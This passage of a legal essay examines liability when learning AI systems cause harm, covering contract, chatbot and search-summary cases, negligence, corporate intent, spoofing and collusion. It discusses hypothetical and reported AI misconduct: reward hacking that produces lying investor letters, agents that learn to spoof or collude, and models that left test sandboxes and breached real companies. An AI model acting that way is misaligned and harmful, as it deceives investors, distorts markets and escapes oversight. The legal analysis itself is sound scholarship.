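The majority's rule applies to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and it depends on there being a programmer whose state of mind a court can examine. The trial judge in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (Singapore International Commercial Court, 2019) had already recognised this limit and expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

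Suppose B2C2 had used a model trained on years of market data and rewarded for profit. During training, the model learns that some buyers will pay any price when orders run out, so it starts quoting 10 Bitcoin whenever orders seem scarce. Its engineers have never discussed this strategy. One engineer wrote the training code, another chose the reward, and a manager approved the model for use, but none of them chose the price or can explain its purpose.

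If Boonen had written that strategy himself to exploit other people's errors, the contracts would have been at risk. Because the model found it, B2C2 can truthfully say that nobody intended it. A company could therefore be in a stronger legal position when its software devises a strategy than when a person does, which can't be what the court wanted.

The court's reasoning offers some protection against this. It refers to the programmer "or the person running the algorithm", so an operator who notices what the model is doing and leaves it on would have the required knowledge. So would an operator who deliberately avoids the logs, since the law treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge. A claimant could also argue that any competent trading firm should expect a profit-seeking model to exploit breakdowns. But showing that the firm should have known is not enough without unconscionable conduct,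 which is hard to prove when the people involved honestly didn't know.

Determinism is also the wrong test. A trained model can be set to always give the same output for the same input, and it would then meet the court's definition even though nobody had decided what that output should be. The rule really depends on whether a human chose the response in advance, as Boonen did and the engineers in the example did not.

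Lord Mance's test works better because it does not require a programmer. It depends on how the trade would look to a reasonable trader, and a price 250 times too high looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. However, the test would not cover a model that had learned to make an extra 2% from other traders' faults, since no one would recognise those trades as errors. Delaware's draft law on artificial intelligence companies would not require a programmer either, because it presumes that the company knows what its AI agent knows.

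### Statutes on automated contracts

Legislators addressed whether programs can make contracts long before *Quoine*. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, calls such programs "electronic agents". Under section 14, two of them can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms.

Section 10 of the Act lets an individual undo a mistake she made in dealing with a company's program if the program gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the mistake promptly and not have benefited from it. This helps a customer who orders 100 lamps instead of 10, but it would not have helped Pulsar, where no individual typed anything. The drafters mostly had in mind programs that stay within preset instructions. In their official comment, they foresaw software that learns from experience and left it to the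 courts to adapt the definition.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a newer template for national laws, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*. According to one of the commission's working papers, the concern behind it is that when a system uses AI to operate "autonomously", it may be difficult to explain what the system did or to trace the output to any party's will.

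UNCITRAL's Article 7 makes the trace unnecessary. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. That person cannot disown the action, such as a sale, solely because the outcome was unexpected.

The same article leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules, so a party may still be able to challenge a surprising contract. One ground is Article 8, which in substance prevents the other side from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known this. Pulsar could not reasonably have expected to pay 250 times the market price. The Singapore judges divided on whether B2C2 should have known that, since its staff were asleep while its software was trading.

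A model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, but businesses can agree in advance which prices are too abnormal for a trade to stand and who may cancel it. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. Quoine was right to include an "aberrant value" warning, but it lost its case partly because it put the warning in the wrong document.

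### What a chatbot tells a customer

A company's software can also cause loss by giving someone wrong information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the reduction. It offered a $200 coupon and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

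British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada's argument would also have failed if call-centre staff had given the information.

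Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees. The lawyer Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools, which is right about whether the chatbot's statement counted as Air Canada's. The finding of fault has much less support. Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care with almost no evidence about how it had built or tested the chatbot. The airline had provided no information about what kind of system it was. A company that presented test results, error rates and a record of corrections would have given the tribunal a harder case. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

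### Google's search summaries

Unlike Air Canada, which knew its fare rules, Google cannot know in advance what its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, will say about every business in Germany. In early 2026, two related publishing companies found that Google's autocomplete suggested adding a word for "scam" to the name of their online shop. The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and invoices for services nobody had ordered. The system had apparently confused the publishers with other firms.

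A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google on 28 May to stop making most of these claims. Operators of ordinary search engines normally have to act only once someone alerts them to an obvious violation, because they merely help users find what others have written. The court held that the summaries were different because they answered the question in their own words, under their own headings, and included accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. It treated the statements as Google's own because Google offers the AI and only Google can influence its algorithms.

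Google objected that users could follow the links and check. The court rejected this excuse, saying that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to verify it. It was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never accused them of anything. This second argument is the best in the judgment, because it applies most strongly when the software makes something up.

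Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, remarks that the case involved an ordinary falsehood but an unusual theory of liability. Four days later, a court in Berlin took nearly the opposite view. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that Google's AI features used its trade marks to recommend cheap imitations of its scents. The court held that the summaries were only a new format for search results, that users understood the content came from other websites, and that Google did not control that content.

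The rulings do not formally conflict. Trade mark law required the perfume company to show that Google had used the marks in its own commercial communication, which the Munich publishers did not have to prove. The facts also differed, since other websites really were comparing the imitations with the originals. But the courts disagree about how much influence Google has over its software. The Munich court's view is more convincing, because choosing the model and its instructions is a form of control even if Google does not choose each sentence.

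The patent law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that treating every generated answer as the provider's own could encourage providers to suppress too much. The Munich court had considered a similar objection and noted that Google could compare a disputed summary with its sources without contacting anyone, but had not done so even after the publishers complained. The Munich ruling is interim, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

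The publishers had asked for an injunction, which does not require fault under German law, so Google had to stop even if it had been as careful as possible. If the publishers had sued for damages under the same part of the civil code, they would also have had to prove intent or negligence.

### When using AI is careless

The question of whose act it was is therefore close to settled. The Canadian tribunal, the Munich court and UNCITRAL all attribute the output to whoever put the software to use, and a US court has treated AI output as the government's own when a federal agency relied on it. Whether anyone was at fault remains open.

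A claimant in negligence must show that the organisation using the system (the deployer) owed her a duty of care and fell below the standard of a reasonable organisation in its position. She must also show that this failure caused her loss and that the deployer could have foreseen that kind of loss. She may also have a claim against the supplier, but the deployer decides where the system runs, what it may do and who monitors it.

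No one can predict exactly what a language model will say to the next customer, so deployers will often argue, plausibly, that they could not have foreseen an error. But a company that knows it can't predict a system's behaviour has good reason to limit what the system may do, and a claimant can use the same unpredictability to show that deploying it without limits was careless.

Whether harm counts as foreseeable depends on how specifically the court describes the risk. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that no one could have expected burned him badly. He won in the House of Lords because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, if a bank's chatbot invents a fee waiver, it is enough that the bank should have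 foreseen wrong answers about fees, even if it did not foresee that particular waiver.

Errors that are unpredictable one at a time can also be quite predictable in bulk. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula in 1947 which treats a failure to take a precaution as careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. English courts weigh the same factors less mechanically. Suppose a travel insurer's chatbot answers a million questions a year, and tests show that one answer in 2,000 wrongly tells a customer that she is covered. If each of those customers loses £600 on average, the expected loss is £300,000 a year. Passing all questions about cover to human staff would prevent nearly all of it and cost £80,000. The insurer cannot say which 500 customers it will mislead, but it knows that there will be about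 500, and by this measure it is careless not to pay for the staff.

The deployer has a better defence when the harm is of a new kind. Suppose the same chatbot, which the insurer set up only to answer questions, gains access to the billing system and cancels a customer's policy. If no one in the industry had seen anything similar and the insurer had tested the chatbot properly, a court might well find that the insurer had taken reasonable care. The next insurer would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care, because the first incident would have made the risk known.

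Claimants also can't rely on the harm alone to show carelessness, as they sometimes can with simpler machines. When a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, a court may infer carelessness because barrels don't normally fall out of windows if people look after them. Language models give some wrong answers however carefully a company runs them, so one wrong answer is little evidence of carelessness. The claimant needs the error rate, the test results and the earlier complaints, all of which the deployer holds.

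### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, removes one possible defence to civil claims against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The governor approved the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

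The state's federation of labour unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The Senate amended it in September 2025 to make clear that defendants can still present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that another person or company was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

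The statute is narrow partly because the defence it bars, that the AI system acted independently, was never a good one. Someone who causes harm can sometimes escape liability if another person's independent act intervened, but an AI system is not a person, and courts had little reason to treat it as one. Barring the defence may still save claimants some time and expense. The statute also applies to every company that used the system, so a hospital or a bank can't avoid it by pointing out that it did not build the model.

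The California statute doesn't make anyone liable without fault, and a claimant in negligence still has to prove a lack of ordinary care. A company sued over its delivery robot can't tell the jury in its defence that the robot acted on its own. But it can call an engineer to testify that no careful company would have expected the robot to do what it did, which gives the jury much the same account.

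## Offences and market rules that require intent

Most serious crimes, and some market rules, have a mental element, meaning that the law requires intent, knowledge or recklessness as well as the act itself. Prosecutors therefore usually have to prove more than a claimant alleging carelessness, who need not show that anyone meant to do harm. A company has no mind, so courts have to attribute a state of mind to it, and American, British and Australian courts have done so in different ways.

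The Law Commission describes a case that tests all of these offences and rules. A company lets an AI system write to investors. The system learns that investors sign more often when it makes false statements about the company's products, so it starts making them. No employee reads the letters before they go out. Section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement to induce someone to enter into certain investment agreements. Even though the letters are false and induce investors to sign, a prosecutor has to show that the company knew the statements were false, or saw the risk that they were and unreasonably took it.

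### An employee's guilt becomes the company's

In the United States, almost any employee's state of mind can count as the company's. The rule comes from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railway's managers had secretly repaid part of the freight charge to companies shipping sugar, although Congress had banned such rebates. The railway argued that a corporation could not commit a crime and that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court rejected these arguments and extended vicarious liability from civil law to criminal law, so a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and for the company's benefit.

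If a salesman, however junior, had written the letters, the company would be in serious trouble. But no person wrote them, and *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that the rule still presupposes a culpable human whose intent the law can attribute to the company.

Some American courts have let prosecutors add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing over several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others knew the reporting rule. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeals court approved that instruction. Other judges distrust this idea. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal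 appeals court in Washington refused to let the government combine what several innocent employees knew to prove that a company had knowingly made false claims.

Even the generous version would do little about the investor letters. Suppose an engineer knows the system is rewarded for signatures, a sales director knows signatures have doubled, and a compliance officer knows the products are mediocre. Together they had good reason to be suspicious. But none of them knew what the letters said, and combining what they knew doesn't create an intention that nobody had.

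### Senior managers in British law

British criminal law has traditionally made companies much harder to prosecute. When an offence requires a mental state, only a senior person's acts and state of mind count as the company's, a rule that the Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability* calls the identification principle. In the leading case, *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had only full-price packets on the shelf, because the store manager had not checked. Tesco could escape conviction if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords held that the store manager was another person, because he was one of hundreds and the company's directing mind was at head office.

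The effect was perverse, because the larger the company, the further its directors were from anything that went wrong. *Meridian*, the case about the investment officer's secret share purchase, loosened the test for some statutes. Parliament has since gone further. From December 2023, a company was guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager committed it, according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced that rule on 29 June 2026 with one covering every offence. The manager must act within her actual or apparent authority, and counts as senior if she plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities.

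Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, warns companies that good compliance procedures are no defence. This is a big change for crimes that humans commit, but it changes nothing for the investor letters, because section 250 defines a senior manager as "an individual" and requires that individual to commit the offence. Software that runs investor relations does a senior manager's job, but it is not an individual. A company that automates its management therefore has fewer people whose offences can make it guilty.

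The remaining possibility is recklessness, which the Law Commission thinks would be difficult to prove because the company might not have foreseen the lies or might reasonably have thought them very unlikely. That is fair for the first company whose system lies in this way. But the same discussion paper describes reward hacking, in which an AI system pursues its target in ways that its developers did not want, and rewarding a system for each signature is an obvious way to cause it. Recklessness still depends on what the manager herself was aware of, so a manager who has read about reward hacking is easier to convict than one who never took an interest in it.

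A separate offence, in force since September 2025, makes large organisations liable for failing to prevent fraud. No one senior has to be involved, but an employee, an agent or someone else providing services for the organisation must still have committed the fraud.

### Intent in the company's systems

Australian judges have come closest to finding a company's intent without finding a guilty employee. In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia held that a college engaged in unconscionable conduct under consumer law when it removed safeguards from its enrolment process. The college's students paid for vocational courses with government loans, and the safeguards had protected people who were unsuitable, or did not realise that they had enrolled, from remaining enrolled when the fees fell due. Ashurst's *High Court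 finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* stresses that the finding did not require evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer.

Two of the seven judges, Michelle Gordon and James Edelman, drew on the work of Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia. Bant's *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022) had proposed treating a company's systems, policies and practices as its state of mind. Gordon wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Cheong's *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine* counts two more judges as supporting Gordon's reasoning, and argues that English courts have been moving the same way without admitting it.

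Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, explains the method using the example of a cook. Someone who claims to be following a cake recipe but produces pancakes may have made a mistake. If pancakes come out every time and the cook never changes anything, the cook means to make pancakes. It doesn't matter whether a food processor did the mixing or the kitchen assistant had intentions of his own. A company likewise knows the critical features of the systems it uses, and if it claims a result was an accident, it has to prove that.

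For the investor letters, a court would look at the reward for signatures, the decision that nobody would read the letters, and above all how the company responded when investors complained. The company could probably show a genuine error if it stopped the letters within a week, but their dishonesty would be its own if they went on for a year. This is a sensible way to distinguish dishonesty from error, and it makes ignorance less useful as a defence.

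It is less convincing about the first letter. Bant insists that code has no autonomy and that a system's settings reveal the company's choices. Here the settings reveal a choice to reward signatures but not a choice to lie, because the model found that method itself. Edelman's version is also narrower than Bant's, because he referred to systems built with the authority of senior people. Bant objects that this could let companies plead ignorance of bad practices that developed unofficially. The college faced a civil penalty, not a criminal charge, so the High Court did not have to decide whether the reasoning extends to criminal law. In an email to other academics, *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, Bant (2024) said that it arguably does.

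### How prosecutors read intent from Coscia's program

American prosecutors have proved intent from the design of a trading program. The offence was spoofing, which Congress made a crime in 2010. Spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it, usually to create a false impression of supply or demand.

Michael Coscia, a commodities trader, commissioned two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader. *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a judgment of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, describes one round of their trading in copper futures. The software first offered five contracts for sale at 32755 (in the exchange's price units), above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. These orders made demand appear to surge, and the five contracts sold.

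Then the software did the same thing in reverse. It bid for five contracts at 32750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765. When the price fell, the software bought the five contracts for less than it had just sold them for and cancelled the large orders. The whole round took about two-thirds of a second. In ten weeks of 2011, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made Coscia $1.4 million.

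Because cancelling orders is not a crime, the prosecution had to show that Coscia intended to cancel his orders when he placed them. His lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and argued that his were real and anybody could trade on them.

The best evidence of intent was the conditions under which the programs cancelled a large order. They did so after a very short time, usually measured in milliseconds, or once the small order had gone through, or as soon as anyone began to fill the large one. The last condition is hard to explain innocently, because a trader who really wants 50 contracts would welcome the first ten. Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and to "pump" the market.

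The trading records fitted this account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. When a regulator asked Coscia why the programs cancelled large orders but not small ones, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." He later testified in his own defence, which Cleary Gottlieb (2017) call rare in a criminal case.

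The jury convicted him on every count in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the verdict in August 2017, holding that the evidence as a whole was enough to prove intent, though no single piece necessarily did. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* cautions that the decision may not support a conviction on trading statistics alone, given how much the court relied on Park's testimony.

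### The case against a programmer

Unlike Park, who was a witness, another programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, was a defendant. His company, Edge Financial Technologies, had built software for Navinder Sarao, a London trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. One function kept sending Sarao's orders to the back of the queue at their price, where other traders were less likely to reach them. The Justice Department's *United States v. Jitesh Thakkar* lists the February 2018 charges as one count of conspiracy and two of spoofing.

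On the spoofing counts, which accused Thakkar of helping Sarao, prosecutors had to prove that Thakkar knew or had reason to know what Sarao was using the software for, and that he substantially assisted Sarao (Perkins Coie, 2019). The trial began in April 2019. Partway through, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because there was no evidence that the two men had made an agreement, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019). The jury could not agree on the other counts. Jurors told the lawyers afterwards that they had split ten to two for acquittal, FinanceFeeds' *Software developer accused of aiding spoofing scheme fails to secure summary judgment* (2019) reports, and the government dropped the case.

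The US futures regulator had also brought a civil case. It dropped its claims against Thakkar, while his company accepted an injunction and agreed to pay $72,600 (Rosen, 2020, *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar*). A settlement can require a company to pay without proof of what its founder knew.

In *Quoine*, the programmer's state of mind decided whether a contract stood. The Thakkar trial shows that a programmer's state of mind may be of little help to prosecutors. Thakkar had written the queue function and knew what it did to an order, but such a function has other uses, and it was Sarao who intended to deceive.

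### A trading model that learns to spoof

A trading agent can learn to spoof, or place decoy orders, without anyone asking it to. David Byrd, a computer scientist, tested this in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). He built a simulated stock market and added an agent that learned by trial and error, with profit as its only reward. The agent discovered spoofing and settled on it as the most profitable strategy. Byrd then added a second program that recognised spoofing patterns and reduced the agent's reward whenever its orders resembled them. The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before.

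If a real fund used the first version, its trading records might look just like Coscia's. Investigators could even feed the model artificial market data and show that it cancels a large order as soon as someone starts to fill it. But they would have no instruction to build a decoy, and no witness like Park to testify about one, because the engineers asked for profit, as every trading firm does.

Under the 1909 rule, the fund becomes guilty only when an employee does, which in practice means when someone first understands the pattern and leaves the model running. Her knowledge that the next thousand large orders will be decoys is strong evidence that she intends them to be. Before that, there may be no crime. Wilful blindness to the order logs does not protect an employee here either, though never having thought to read them probably does. Byrd's experiment makes such ignorance harder to excuse,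 since it shows that the risk exists and that a firm can reduce it, but failing to reduce it is still only carelessness. Regulators may do better with market rules that don't require intent, which some jurisdictions have.

### Collusion without an agreement

Models can also learn to stop competing with each other. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In the simulation, a few speculators receive private information about what an asset is worth. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders, which include random trades by people with no information. If the speculators compete, each trades heavily on the private information, so the price moves quickly towards the true value and little profit is left. If they acted as a cartel, they would trade less heavily and share a larger profit.

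Each speculator was a separate program using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method that keeps a running score for every action in every situation. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to earn more than they would have by competing.

The programs kept profits high in two ways. When there was little random trading and prices responded weakly to information, a program could detect from the price that somebody had traded too heavily. The programs learned to hold back, and to respond to signs of cheating with a burst of heavy trading that made it unprofitable, as a human cartel does to discipline its members. When there was more random trading, the price no longer revealed cheating, but profits still stayed high. Heavy trading produced some large losses through bad luck, and the programs abandoned it before they had tried it often enough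 to learn that it was profitable. The researchers call the first mechanism artificial intelligence and the second artificial stupidity. Both made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

These were simple programs in a stylised market, so the results don't show that funds are colluding today. They do show that the harm can arise without the agreement that American antitrust law requires. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and charging the same high price as a competitor is lawful if each firm decided on it independently. The programs that punished cheating had something resembling an agreement, though no human made it, while the others had only learned the same flawed behaviour.

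So far, the courts have dealt with easier cases, in which competitors bought pricing software from the same supplier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and tenants accused landlords of using it to fix rents. In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let the main claims proceed because the tenants had plausibly alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data knowing that their competitors were doing the same. The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in 2024. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old. The company admitted no wrongdoing.

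Guests at Las Vegas hotels had less success in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), where they complained that competing hotels used the same supplier's software to recommend room prices. By the time the case reached the federal appeals court for the western states, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. They argued instead that each hotel's licence for the software restrained trade. The court rejected this argument because buying the same pricing tool as a competitor does not by itself limit competition, and the guests did not allege that the software passed confidential data between the hotels.

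The cases differ because of the pooled data, since pooling is human conduct that a court could call an agreement. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's speculators needed neither a common supplier nor confidential data. If five funds each trained their own model and the models learned to trade less aggressively, neither case would help a prosecutor much. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, would not help either, because it covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use in common.

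### When AI models broke into real companies

In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had got out of their test environments, reached the open internet and breached other organisations. *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* (Stan, 2026) reports that no human had told the models to attack those organisations, and that nobody is quite sure who is liable. Until then, this problem for computer-crime law had been mostly hypothetical.

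Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is the most useful account for this purpose. It covers four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment.

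The main American computer-crime statute punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Its British counterpart requires the accused to know that the access is unauthorised. The tester who started the exercise intended the model to break into something, but he thought the target was a simulation his employer had set up. A human security consultant who attacks the wrong company because a client gave her the wrong address has made a mistake but probably not committed a crime, and the same applies to the tester. Whoever misconfigured the network may have been careless, but that does not amount to intent.

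The models' own conduct is more troubling. If an employee running the test by hand had noticed signs that the target was a real business, deliberately avoided checking and carried on, a prosecutor could argue that he was wilfully blind. Under the 1909 rule, his guilt would be the company's. The models behaved similarly enough for Anthropic to call their conduct misaligned, but it has no such legal effect, because a model has no guilt to attribute to the company.

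A first incident therefore probably involves no crime, which is the right result for an honest misconfiguration. The case for prosecution would be stronger if managers knew that their models had reached real systems and kept testing them with the same setup. Even then, prosecutors would have to argue that knowing of a risk amounted to intending to enter somebody's computer, which would be difficult. The companies whose systems the models entered would do better to sue for negligence. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, expects that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

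### Proposals to fill the gap

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI systems lack intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. The law could require reasonable care in designing and using a system, or presume that the system intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does. Their guiding principle is that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

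This works quite well for the model that learned to spoof. If it cancels nearly every large order as soon as somebody begins to fill it, it would count as intending to cancel. Honest traders cancel most of their orders too, but a court could separate them by the same comparisons that the jury saw in *Coscia*. Whether the principle makes a company liable, though, depends on when the company answers for its employees. An American company would answer for a junior salesman's lies and so, by analogy, for the software that wrote the investor letters. In Britain, a junior salesman's lies would generally not have made the company guilty of the section 89 offence, so treating the software like him would generally not make it guilty either.

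*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) defends a similar approach by arguing that legal intent was never simply a description of someone's state of mind. Courts have always inferred it, imputed it and sometimes invented it to serve a purpose. That is true, and it is a good reason to let a regulator fine the fund, but not to send an engineer to prison for a strategy she knew nothing about. The presumption of intent in Delaware's draft law avoids this problem because it applies to the company and not to its staff.

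Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, argues that the law should treat a company's software as part of its mind. He draws on a theory by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They imagined a man with memory loss who writes everything in a notebook, consults it constantly and trusts what he reads there, and they concluded that the notebook was part of his mind. In a passage from his paper quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, Diamantis writes that the law must sometimes treat companies "as if they 'know' information stored on their servers" and as if they "intend" what their automated systems decide.

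This view is attractive because a company could no longer escape a finding of intent by replacing employees with software. But it needs a limit on when software counts as part of the company's mind. A bank's servers hold the records of every payment its customers make, so a bank that knew everything on them would know about every money launderer it had failed to catch. The notebook example suggests a limit, because the man reads the notebook and relies on it. By that test, the bank knows what its systems retrieve and act on, and the fund whose model learned to spoof is responsible for the orders the model sent. Even if the model is part of the fund's mind, a court still has to infer what the model intended from its behaviour.

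Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework, Operational Agency, that treats an AI system's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the standard of care. They then use a diagram of causes and effects to trace the harm back to the developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users whose choices contributed to it. They call this a "permeable" legal fiction because a court looks through the AI at the humans behind it and never treats the system as a legal person.

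The learned spoofer's goal was profit, which is lawful and isn't evidence of deception. Its predictions are more revealing. If the model forecast how other traders would react to its large orders, and placed them only when it predicted that the price would move, it was using the orders as bait. But this is evidence about the model. It shows what the engineers intended only if they knew about it, and the framework cannot show whether they did. The framework would help most with the safety features. If the fund had a program that detected spoofing and switched it off for this model because it reduced profits, a jury could treat that as evidence of intent by whoever gave the order.

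## Duties to supervise trading systems

A fund whose trading model learns to spoof may have committed no crime if nobody there meant to deceive anyone. A financial regulator may still be able to act against it, because firms that trade by computer must have limits, tests and monitoring, and a firm that lacks them breaks the rules whatever its staff intended. The regulator can therefore investigate whether the firm had the controls that should have stopped the orders.

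### The American rule on market access

Investors generally have to trade on American stock exchanges through a registered broker or dealer. Before 2010, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders under the broker's name without checking the orders first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, ended this practice by adopting Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010).

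The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to set a credit or capital threshold for each customer and for itself before any trading. The broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed a threshold, have an abnormal price or size, or look like duplicates. They must do this before the order reaches the market, because a later report cannot prevent the loss.

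These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund can't run the checks on its own orders, however good its technology. The only exception is that a broker may hand certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer and knows the end client better than the broker does. The broker can't hand over the financial limits, and it remains responsible for the whole system.

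The broker must review at least once a year whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The certification is based on periodic tests of the controls, according to *Market Access Rule*, a guide from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.

Suppose a fund's AI agent trades through a broker that has given the fund a $50 million limit. If the agent tries to sell $200 million of shares, the broker's system should block the order without anyone having to work out why the agent placed it. But if the agent sells $40 million of the wrong shares at ordinary prices, the order will pass every check. The rule protects the market and the broker from very large errors, but it doesn't ensure that the agent trades well.

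The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", so a broker whose sensible limits fail in an unforeseeable way has a defence. This standard is close to negligence, except that the rule lists most of the precautions in advance and a broker can breach it without harming anyone.

### The European rules

The European Union regulates the same risk through MiFID II, its main law on investment firms. Article 17 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems, trading limits and controls that prevent erroneous orders. The EU has since amended the article to tie these duties to its law on digital resilience (Better Regulation, *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*). Britain kept equivalent rules when it left the EU.

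The details are in a technical standard known as RTS 6. Before launching an algorithm, a firm must test it away from the live market and set limits on its prices, order sizes and positions. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch and every substantial update. The firm must also record the date and nature of each material change to the software, who made it and who approved it.

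Once the algorithm is trading, the firm must block orders that exceed set prices, values or volumes, and cap the number of messages it sends to an exchange. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, the system must switch off until a designated employee turns it back on. The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both watch the trading in real time. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from.

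RTS 6 also requires compliance officers to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and risk staff to have enough authority to challenge the traders. Every year the firm must test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months, and write a validation report for senior management to approve.

The American rule focuses on the point where a firm sends orders to the market, while the European rules also cover how the firm built and approved its software. The European rules require firms to monitor all their orders automatically for signs of manipulation. A fund whose model learned to spoof would therefore have to explain why its monitoring missed the spoofing, even if no prosecutor could show that anyone intended it.

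### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

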